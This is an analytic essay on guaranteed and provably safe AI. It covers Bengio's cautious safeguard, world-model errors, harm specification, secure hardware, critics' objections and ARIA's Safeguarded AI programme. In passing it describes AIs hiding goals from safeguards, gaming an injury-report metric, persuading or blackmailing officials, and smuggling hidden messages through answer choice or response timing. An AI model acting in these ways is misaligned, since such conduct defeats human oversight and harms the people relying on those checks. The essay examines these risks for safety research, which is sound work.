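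Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. As long as it does, the true risk is no higher than the highest estimate from any theory in the set. This gives a bound of the form ε + δ, but δ here covers only the chance that the data remove the true theory from the set when it was on the original list. If nobody put the true theory on that list, its prior probability is zero and the theorem gives no protection. Researchers can make this δ as small as they like by lowering α, but that doesn't reduce the chance that the true theory was never listed.

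They tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers that explodes if a payout is too high, so the highest-paying levers are also the most dangerous. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts. Keeping δ at 1% in this setting requires an α below about 1 in 100,000. When α was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the safeguard rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The threshold for rejecting an action also matters, because if every permitted action carries a 10% risk, an agent that takes 25 actions has a 93% chance of an explosion.

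*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes to build such a safeguard around "Scientist AI", a system that would predict the effects of other AIs' actions and block any action whose predicted harm exceeds a threshold. The paper leaves open whether this would guarantee safety, especially if the other AIs hide their goals. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design, announced a formal safety case, by a team under Yoshua Bengio, for the design.

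The safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues that the predictor's answers approach those of ideal Bayesian reasoning as computing power grows. If a safeguard based on ideal reasoning would keep the risk acceptable, then in the limit the real safeguard does too. The main theorem extends this to every stage of training but needs a further assumption. Both results assume that the ideal safeguard is good enough. Whether it is depends on the theories it starts with and on what it counts as harm, so more computing power alone cannot make the assumption true.

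### Errors in learned world models

Researchers have recently measured how well learned models predict the effects of actions. Many of these models generate video. *WMEval* (2026) compares such models with physical simulations and finds that plausible-looking results can still get physical quantities or chains of cause and effect wrong. A model may also respond correctly to an immediate command but wrongly predict what follows from it.

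*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested seven learned models that developers could use to evaluate robots. The researchers ran the same robot controllers in each model and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. In one simulator, they looked for small changes to a scene that sharply changed how often a controller succeeded. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes and compared each model's predictions for each pair. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95%), the learned model understated the change in success rate.

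In one task, a robot arm had to handle a bottle. In the simulator, the arm succeeded every time when the bottle was at an angle of −60° and never when it was at −80°. Four of the learned models predicted that moving from −60° to −80° would improve the arm's chances, and one predicted no effect. The other two predicted a decline of only 20 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues chose scenes close to a sharp drop in success, so the 95% figure does not apply to scene changes in general. But a safety case needs to be accurate near such drops. It also needs to be accurate about how a robot fails, because dropping a bottle on someone's foot is more dangerous than missing the bottle, and average success rates do not distinguish the two. The model that best tracked which controllers succeed more often had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator on success rates, but only 0.05 on the stage at which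 each controller fails. When the researchers ran the simulator a second time, the two runs agreed at 0.94 and 0.90 on these measures, so random variation explains little of the gap.

Using a model to choose actions makes its errors more dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that errors can accumulate over a long prediction and that a planner can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly rates one route in 1,000 as fast and safe. A robot that picks routes at random will seldom take it, but one that searches all 1,000 for the fastest safe route may take it every time. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether a controller can exploit a model's mistakes, such as physically impossible contacts between objects. It also warns that a visually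 convincing simulator can rank controllers in the wrong order.

The slot-machine experiment avoided this danger because the researchers had included the true theory in the list. With learned models of a warehouse, a planner may find a route that looks safe in every model only because all of them were trained on the same incomplete data, in which case ε would be tiny and δ large.

The failures of the video models that Zhang and colleagues tested count against the shortcut of training a large video model and then proving things about what happens in its videos. They are not evidence against models that experts have audited, because the tested models are only at Level 1.

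### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would not tell us which outcomes to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. It uses a causal model, which contains equations for how some variables depend on others, so that we can work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Each outcome has a utility between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and the model also has a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if:

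- the outcome has a lower utility than the default, and
- another action would have led to an outcome with a higher utility.

Suppose an automated prescriber gives a patient with meningitis a drug that cures the infection but damages her hearing, an outcome we give a utility of 0.7. Another drug would have cured her completely, for a utility of 1. If the default is what happens to untreated patients, say 0.2, the prescriber did no harm. If the default is the usual result of good treatment, say 0.9, it did. The causal model is the same in both cases, and the answer depends on what we think a patient is entitled to expect. If instead every available treatment would have damaged her hearing, the prescriber did no harm under either default.

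The definition also needs a good account of causation. Suppose two robots each block the same fire exit, and someone cannot get out. On a simple reading, neither robot caused the harm, because if either had stayed away, the other would still have blocked the exit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the full definition of causation is more complicated than the version they use, and they expect any such definition to be hard to apply in a complex world model.

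A specification can instead use something easier to measure, such as the number of injuries that workers report. This number may track harm well until a system starts to optimise it. An AI that manages the warehouse could reduce it by making the report form longer. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate to restrain a capable planner, and that it should be possible to satisfy completely, so that the system has no reason to keep trying to improve its score.

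Bengio and colleagues consider a system that learns about harm from records. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so no amount of data can show which of them describes what we care about. Their cautious method can keep both theories. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the safeguard blocks the tampering before it happens. This works only until the records first go wrong, because from then on the data favour the theory about records.

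The same method could handle disagreement about what "harm" means. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving an AI a rule in ordinary language and having it keep several formal interpretations, each with a probability. The safeguard could then block any action that is harmful under a plausible interpretation. But the specialists who judged MYCIN split evenly over whether penicillin alone was acceptable for one patient with meningitis, and a safeguard that counted both views as plausible would have blocked penicillin alone. If some of the specialists had also thought a second antibiotic needlessly risky, the safeguard would have blocked the combination too, and the patient would have gone untreated.

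## Provable safety in the physical world: DNA synthesis, secure hardware and the critics

The warehouse engineers had to allow for wet floors and running workers, but not for anyone trying to make their robot hit someone. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wanted guarantees that would hold against deliberate attackers, including AI systems more intelligent than any human. They considered a plot in which terrorists use an AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA, and spread it with drones. The safeguards they proposed would block the plot at every stage. Design software would output only molecules that were provably safe for humans, chips would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would operate only with a proof of safety. Tegmark (2023), in the December talk *Provably Safe AI*, described the goal as making harm "impossible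 according to the laws of physics".

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay was largely a response to these claims. He predicted five limitations on what verification can do about serious AI threats in the near future:

1. Guarantees will cover only rough approximations of the physical world, over short periods.
2. The most serious threats are too complex to model.
3. Nobody can measure the starting conditions that the models would need.
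4. AI will not help enough with the modelling until it is superintelligent, which is too late.
5. Nobody can tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them without continual physical inspection.

### From matching sequences to predicting disease

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules to match a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T that someone types in. A proof that it never makes a dangerous pathogen could mean at least four things:

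| Guarantee | What people would have to formalise | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| It never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens | Text comparison and the machine's control program | The list is complete |
| It makes only sequences that a safety board has signed | Digital signatures and the control program | The board judges well and keeps its signing key secret |
| It never makes a virus that can enter human cells | How viral proteins interact with the proteins on the surface of human cells | Other kinds of harm do not matter |
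| It never makes anything that harms people | Human bodies, and what people do with the product | The definition of harm is right |

The top two rows deal only with strings of letters. For the second, a verifier would have to prove that the control program sends the chemical unit only sequences that carry a valid signature. The seL4 team has proved much harder properties. This guarantee is also safer than checking sequences against a list of pathogens, because it blocks every unsigned sequence, including dangerous ones that the list would miss.

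The trusted base includes the chemical unit, which has to make what the program specifies, and the signature method. Cryptographers assume that forging a signature is too hard in practice, and Omohundro accepts that a proof has to include such assumptions as extra axioms.

The bottom row would require modelling most of medicine. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples at both extremes. In one, the world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", and an AI verifies for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Elsewhere, they list a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens as an easy early project that needs no complex world model.

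Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, criticised the ambitious version in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates overclaim. He said that requiring synthesisers to verify that DNA is safe for humans is asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists cannot yet account for all the DNA and RNA in the human body, and the calculations would involve quantum chemistry.

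Omohundro replied, in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that he and Tegmark had never proposed automating the decision about which sequences are safe. They assumed that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and they wanted to stop a rogue AI from making anything else. That is a sensible project, but the stronger claim that the critics attacked does appear in the 2023 paper, which called for design software whose products are provably safe for humans. The example about molecular structures and pathology calls for much the same.

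### Hardware that runs only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro's other bold proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. Each chip would contain a small proof checker that the chip's owner cannot alter, and would run a program only if it came with a valid proof that it obeys the chip's rules.

The rules can be short. In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, a chip needs a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, and a regulator can shut down every AI that depends on such chips by no longer issuing tokens. The specification is that the chip runs only while it holds an unexpired token. To prove this, engineers need a model of the chip's clock and of the signatures on the tokens, but no theory of what the AI is thinking. Omohundro has described such hardware as a way to put hard limits on AIs' computing power and their ability to copy themselves.

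Proving that the chip will behave as designed is much harder when its owner is an enemy who can heat it, irradiate it or cut it open. Tegmark and Omohundro would surround it with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields, and have the device erase its secret keys when it detects tampering. Ideally, they want proofs that it would detect "*every* physically possible attack". Like Reiter's axioms, such a proof needs a complete list of causes, but here an opponent is also searching for causes missing from the list.

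One of their own examples shows how hard it is to complete the list. Researchers hid a capacitor in a chip, and a rarely used instruction charged it a little at a time until it opened a back door. Omohundro has also pointed to Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. In the digital model of memory, a cell changes only when a program writes to it, so the model cannot represent this attack.

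Engineers could over-approximate by treating anything unusual as an attack. The device might then erase its keys after a bump in a delivery van. An attacker who could not steal the keys could still disable the device by shaking it. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this risk.

Dickson asked how a buyer would know that a chip matches a design that had been proved secure, with no back door or manufacturing defect. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot even see the machine. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, proposes cryptographic authentication. For example, the manufacturer could put a secret key in each chip, and the chip could prove its identity by answering a challenge that only a holder of the key could answer.

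A correct answer shows that something holding the key replied, but not that every wire is in the right place. Ammann accepts that people must also be able to trust the hardware. Authentication therefore moves much of the inspection from millions of machines to the factories that make them. This does reduce the work, but Dickson is right that some inspection is still necessary.

Hardware suits the proposal better than biology does, because engineers can design a system so that it can be verified, as the seL4 team did, but they cannot redesign the human body. Omohundro stresses that he wants to design systems this way instead of verifying arbitrary existing ones, so undecidability results do not rule out his approach.

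### Bridges, ships and adversaries

Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols and not the world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that the program contained no bugs of certain kinds, but not that the rover would land safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure. If verification removed all of the software risk, the chance of failure would fall from about 50% to about 40%.

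Hatfield-Dodds similarly argued that world models move the problem without solving it, because someone still has to convince him that the model matches the world. Both critics are repeating, with new examples, what Bar-Hillel told McCarthy in 1958 and what Smith wrote about models in 1985.

Omohundro answered Dickson with the example of bridges. Engineers have built millions of them using precise rules about structures and materials, and some have stood for centuries. If people wrote these rules in Lean, an AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

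Another participant objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said the formal model therefore needs to include them.

Adversaries pose a problem beyond the lesson of logicist AI, since neither McCarthy's airport example nor MYCIN's diagnoses involved one. An adversary searches for gaps in a model that an accident would expose only by chance. In the ε + δ bound, δ is the chance that every model is wrong, and a low estimate of δ from ordinary use gives little assurance if an attacker can choose the conditions. Adversaries are also the best argument for proof, because even after a system passes a million tests, an attacker can pick an input that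 nobody tested.

Omohundro also cited the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A reader asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The calculation is impossible from basic physics, and it is trivial from a circuit diagram only because the power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro replied that engineers cannot prevent every physical failure but can bound its probability and limit the damage. That goal is reasonable but much more modest than making harm physically impossible, and it relies on failure rates from maintenance records and tests.

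Dickson's phrase "over short periods" matters because the guarantee also weakens with time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 per hour, that lower bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year.

Ammann replies that short guarantees are still useful if people renew them regularly, or if a simpler backup controller can always take over. But rerunning the same proof every day does not improve the model, so the yearly figure rises only if someone also compares the model with the world and catches errors before they do harm.

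### What known physics can and cannot settle

Omohundro's most ambitious reply to Dickson was that we already have a complete formal theory of everyday matter. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. The Standard Model has held up at energies of up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10.

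This answers one old worry well. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". A revision that matters only near black holes would not affect a DNA synthesiser.

Appealing to the known laws of physics does not answer Dickson, because nobody can calculate from these laws what a virus will do to a patient. The participants in the discussion could not even agree on whether physicists who had never seen ice could work out from the laws how water freezes. In practice, engineers use separate models for steel, fluids and circuits, and take much of the data from experiments. Each model leaves out details of the level below, and Rowhammer exploits one such detail. So although known physics gives us good reason to think that a true model of the synthesiser and the patient exists, it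 does not provide that model.

Tegmark and Omohundro also used logic to argue that there is no alternative to proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any sentence that is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if nobody could ever prove that a machine is safe, there must be some way for it to be unsafe, and a powerful enough AI may find it.

This is correct for a computer with finitely many states and axioms that fully determine what it does. For a machine in the physical world, the unsafe situation may be one that the axioms allow but that could never happen. Suppose a robot drives quickly through a swing door in a building without draughts, where nobody else ever touches the door. The robot may never hit the door, but there is no proof of this if the axioms allow the door to close at any moment. The lack of a proof can therefore mean either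 that the robot is dangerous or that the axioms are too weak, and we can't tell which from the theorem.

Some people who think superintelligence would be disastrous reject the demand for proof altogether. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It, answers no. It argues that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, and that we might be wrong about how the real world works.

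### Cells and starting conditions

Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Ammann replied that a guarantee does not need such precision. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. Researchers would pair each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model what happens in a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. For example, 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins would give 30,000 small problems instead of one enormous one. The method would treat every virus that can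 enter a human cell as harmful, so it would also block some useful gene therapies.

This shows that Dickson was wrong to treat full simulation as the only option. But the 30,000 small problems are still very hard, because a proof has to rule out every shape or movement of the proteins that could let the virus in, and a simulation that finds none may have missed one. Surface proteins also vary from person to person. And the test covers only viruses, whereas the bacteria that cause cholera do their damage without entering the patient's cells. Ammann concedes that a full defence along these lines is beyond present capabilities.

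Hatfield-Dodds replied to her that it is "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. This is too strong as a general statement, since the warehouse model and the bounds on the ACAS Xu networks are both examples, though nobody has yet produced one for disease.

A model also needs to start from the right state. Dickson's example is a map of a piece of human brain, which scientists at Google completed in 2024. It covered about a millionth of the brain and took up 1.4 petabytes, so a complete map at the same level of detail would take up 1.4 million petabytes. McCarthy had noted in 1986 that people reason without good measurements, but the logicists' main trouble was writing the axioms, so Dickson's objection about measurement adds a further difficulty.

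Ammann's reply is that exact predictions need complete data but bounds often do not. An example Omohundro mentioned shows why. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys the equation m(d²x/dt²) = −kx, where x is its distance from the resting point. If v is its speed, its energy is:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The rate of change of E is v(m(dv/dt) + kx). The equation of motion makes the bracket zero, so E never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, so x never exceeds √(2E/k). If the spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 1 joule, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. We can prove this for all future time without knowing where the weight started or how fast it was moving.

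The proof works because a simple quantity stays constant under the equation and nobody pushes the weight. Engineers know such quantities for many machines, but nobody knows one for a brain or for an infection, in which a few virus particles can multiply into billions.

Dickson also accused the proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. This is a fair criticism of Tegmark's talk but not of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, which allows bounds on probabilities. He gave a better argument in the discussion of his essay, where he said that a synthesiser that makes a weapon 1% of the time is unacceptable, and that even proving with 50% confidence that it is harmless would take almost as detailed a model of the body as proving it with certainty. This argument is convincing for the bottom row of the table of guarantees, but it does not apply to something like a brake, because engineers can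 measure how often brakes fail without modelling every atom in them.

### Time, cost and an unpickable lock

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do most of the work. Dickson agreed that AI would help find proofs but doubted it would help enough with the models. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning, and he did not think many more artificial experts would be enough. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find surprising consequences of it, while people check the result.

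AI has since become extremely good at proving theorems, as Omohundro predicted in 2024, but Dickson had already conceded that point. His doubt about models is partly about the experiments needed to build them. More experts can write axioms faster, but they still have to wait for cell cultures to grow.

Hatfield-Dodds first argued that even a small language model has far too many weights for anyone to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but points out that the framework does not try to verify them. Its guarantee concerns what the AI's outputs do in the world model.

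His objection to replacing neural networks with verified software is stronger. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program that people can verify. They expect no loss of performance, because they think networks are better than other software at learning but not at running what they have learned. Tegmark described a small success in which a network learned to add binary numbers, an automatic tool converted the network into a Python program, and a verifier proved the program correct for all numbers.

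Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The evidence so far supports him, since nobody has found a short, exact method for recognising a pedestrian like the one children learn for addition.

He also thinks it is unstable to rely on AI tools that only answer questions, because someone can ask for the best next action, send the answer to a robot and repeat. Omohundro's remedy is a gatekeeper that blocks any action without a valid proof, but it protects people only from AIs that have to pass through it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want governments to require gatekeepers in all sufficiently powerful hardware, much as they require evidence of safety before a company can sell a drug. Without such a law, a developer who skips the proofs will usually have the cheaper and more capable product.

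The two sides agreed on a test. In *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of projects, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds called the idea "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and bet $10,000 against $1,000 that it would not succeed. A co-author of the framework took the bet. To win, the supporters need a verified design that allows at least a thousand different keys, and at least three working locks, by the end of 2026. Experts who have the full plans must then fail to pick the lock during 2027. About six months after the bet, the co-author put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10% because no relevant project had started.

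A lock has few moving parts and no biology, but its specification is already difficult to write. Readers asked whether an electronic key that senses the pins and adjusts its shape would count as a pick, and whether a robot arm that takes the real key from someone's pocket would. Omohundro suggested physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a burglar cannot learn about the correct key by probing the keyhole. This is a good example of designing a system to make its security easier to prove, although someone still has to show that no vibration or sound carries information about the key between the two parts.

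### A sound model of human psychology

Ammann limits the framework to fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not think it suits chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates cite such closed fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite AI in general to argue that guarantees are necessary.

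The two aims conflict most clearly over manipulation. Ammann says the framework is meant for AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. A reader asked her to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it, but she did not answer in the discussion.

Another reader tried to, using Ammann's own defence against hidden messages. An AI could hide a message in a correct design by choosing among several correct versions. With 1,023 correct answers to choose from, plus the option to decline, it could convey 10 bits. If it must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. The reader proposed assuming that no message of fewer than N bits can manipulate a person, and limiting how often people use the AI so that the total stays below N.

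This model has the right form because it assumes only one limit on how minds work, just as the warehouse model assumes only a top speed for the workers' paths. But nobody knows N, whereas engineers can measure how fast people run. The reader pointed out that N probably depends on time, since a thousand hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than a thousand over a year. The reader also noted that an AI could leak extra bits through how long it takes to answer. A limit of 100 bits would also allow only about 21 freely chosen letters, too few for most of what people want from an AI.

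Engineers could instead assume that a person might do anything after reading a message, but they could then prove very little about a system in which people make important decisions. The more feasible guarantees in this field all involve such decisions. A safety board signs the DNA sequences, and a regulator issues the tokens. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that AIs would persuade, bribe or blackmail officials, and they want secure hardware to enforce the rules so that no small group can break them. People still have to write those rules and vote on changes. If an AI persuades the board to sign a dangerous sequence, the synthesiser will make it without violating any theorem proved about the machine.

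## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

The debate over guaranteed safe AI had mostly been about systems that nobody had built. Meanwhile, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt so far to build what the framework describes. David Dalrymple, the framework paper's first author, designed the programme and became its director. He planned to demonstrate it on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains, but in 2026 ARIA made software security the main demonstration instead. The reasons for the change matter because, if a well-funded team had tried to model a power grid and failed, that would be much better evidence about verified AI than the history of the 1980s.

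### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI act only with a proof certificate showing that its behaviour stays within agreed limits of risk. Setting one up for a particular job takes three steps:

1. General-purpose AI models help human experts write a world model and a specification, which people then audit.
2. A training process adapts a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to verify.
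3. Other AI models search for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a small, formally verified program checks the proof.

If verification fails while the system is running, a backup controller takes over, as in the warehouse.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
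| TA1: modelling and proof tools | Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts without mathematical training model systems such as power grids and epidemics |
| TA2: machine learning | An AI that provably meets such a specification could not compete economically | A learned controller that has proved safety bounds and outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
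| TA3: applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation that uses such a system in its actual operations |

TA1 was a deliberate departure from logicist AI. Dalrymple wrote that people cannot hard-code the modelling language "as the pioneers of good old-fashioned AI imagined", and he cited Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". He wanted a meta-ontology, a framework in which people can write many ontologies, instead of a fixed ontology like MYCIN's. Differential equations are one example, since the same notation can describe a pump or an epidemic once somebody has chosen the variables. The people and AI models that describe each system choose its variables, and they may still leave out a relevant concept, such as death, which MYCIN's builders omitted.

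He also hoped the programme would change how countries and companies compete over AI. In his simple game-theory model, rivals could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. For this to be rational, the approach would have to reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in less than 15 years and meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

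The programme never aimed to model the whole open world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for applications offering £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects, kept to the kind of well-understood, non-chaotic field that Ammann recommends for the framework. It also excluded phenomena that are hard to measure. The problems were meant to be difficult because they involved many components.

### Routing a van of vaccine

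Medicine supply chains fit this description well. Ink & Switch, a research lab, cites estimates that Europe loses €4 billion worth of vaccines a year when refrigerated transport or storage fails, and that the global pharmaceutical industry loses more than $35 billion a year because products get too hot or too cold. ARIA paid the start-up HASH to study how AI could safely manage these supply chains.

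Suppose an AI chooses routes for vans carrying a vaccine that must stay between 2 °C and 8 °C. The world model has to combine several kinds of description, and Ink & Switch list an established mathematical language for each. Differential equations describe how a batch warms. A state machine describes whether a cooling unit is working or broken. Petri nets describe competition for shared resources such as space in a cold store, and HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* presents them as central to modelling business processes. The model also needs probabilities for events such as breakdowns.

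Suppose a batch leaves at 5 °C and warms by at most 1.5 °C an hour without cooling. If the cooling unit breaks down, the driver has at least two hours to reach a cold store. The gatekeeper could therefore approve a route only if every point on it is within two hours of a store with a free slot.

This rule is not enough for two vans, because both might rely on the same slot. If a heatwave stops both cooling units, only one batch can be saved. A Petri net represents each free slot as a token, and unloading a van uses up one token. A verifier that explores the net would find the state where the second van waits outside a full store, and reject the plan. If the AI reserves a slot for each van before departure, the plan can pass.

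The engineers can check the warming rate by parking a van in the sun with its cooling off. The two-hour driving limit is harder to guarantee, because an accident can close a motorway. If the model allows for delays of any length, no van can leave. The proof also assumes that the cold store's records are right, but someone may have put other boxes in the reserved slot without recording it.

The specification is also difficult to write. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If a vaccine-routing AI does nothing, no clinic receives vaccine, so an AI that supplied only half the clinics would count as doing no harm to patients at the others. As with the meningitis patient, the company would have to compare outcomes with a different default, such as its present delivery schedule.

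According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, HASH's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA does not list a certified controller among the project's results.

Another pilot, which the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page dates from February 2025 to May 2026, dealt with electric cars, heat pumps and batteries connected to the British power grid. Controlling millions of such devices centrally would take too much computing and communication. Programs that learn to coordinate could control them instead, but according to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, grid operators do not adopt these programs because they lack safety guarantees.

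### The change of plan

TA2 was the programme's largest single award. In June 2025, ARIA offered £18 million, almost a third of the total budget, for one organisation to do all the machine-learning work (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). Applications closed on 1 October.

On 28 November, ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that day, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that general models would soon have many of the abilities TA2 was meant to develop, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. He had already told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, but he had not thought of cancelling the selection so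 late until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it at once.

Dalrymple also widened TA1 from the control of physical systems to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, covering software, hardware and systems of many AI agents. His "leading hypothesis" for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He said he was moving towards software partly because AI might change society sooner than he had expected and results come faster in information technology, and partly because people would need tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects by themselves.

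ARIA made cybersecurity the main focus of the applications only in 2026, when it also dropped the planned second call for physical systems. That call would have given two to four teams about £8 million to build working products. The original aim was to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Existing pilots could run to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few of them.

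Dalrymple then became the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, its technical specialist from the start, replaced him as director.

The theory work had narrowed as well. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog Azimuth, reports that Dalrymple had separated all but a few of the theory teams from the main project and left them free to pursue their own ideas. Baez, an outside observer, thought that combining all their formalisms would have been a huge job. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them active and 7 closed. Together, the projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages.

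### The second thesis

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which replaced Dalrymple's thesis in May 2026, moves the £18 million from TA2 to the tools. Ammann promises an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware designs and models. The agents would share a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. She expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, so the toolkit should also help people find gaps in these, for example by showing them edge cases and comparing a running system's observations with its world model.

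She no longer plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning organisation. She has also dropped the aim of building international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, because she thinks such agreement is now less likely to come in time. The new aim is to make society more resilient.

Physical systems remain in the thesis as a later goal, with no date. Ammann also hopes to make scientific models of climate, epidemics and the economy easier to audit. She suggests that verifiers may have to check these models for "consistency" instead of "correctness", much as Smith proposed for all program verification in 1985. A verifier could then show that two parts of an epidemic model use consistent assumptions about how people travel, but not that those assumptions are correct.

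The first applications are much narrower. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, limits its claims to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. It calls the set of possible attacks of this kind "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". The definition excludes attacks that deceive staff, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with a supplier's product or use physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from attacks that such proofs do not cover.

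One of ARIA's suggested projects is a program that decides which devices on a private network may reach one another. The specification requires that only authorised devices can find and reach the resources the rules allow. The proof would assume that the system that issues identities can be trusted, so it would not cover a caller who persuades the help desk to register a stranger's laptop.

ARIA acknowledges that specifications may be incomplete and assumptions may fail, and plans to pay an independent team to attack each system. In each eight-week cycle, the builders would have six weeks to build and verify a component, the attackers one week to try to break it, and everyone one week to review the results. People who gain nothing from the proof's success would therefore judge whether the model is adequate. Neither MYCIN's nor Cyc's builders arranged this as a regular part of development.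 In early December 2026, ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to announce the successful teams in the coming months, so these projects have no results yet.

### Did the world prove too hard to model?

Given the history of logicist AI, we would expect the programme to retreat from the open world to systems that people have designed and can describe completely. The strongest evidence that it did is that verified software, which ARIA left out of its 2024 call for applications, was the main demonstration less than two years later. ARIA had left it out because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. It explained that such projects need only a simplified gatekeeper, since the world model is implicit in the specification.

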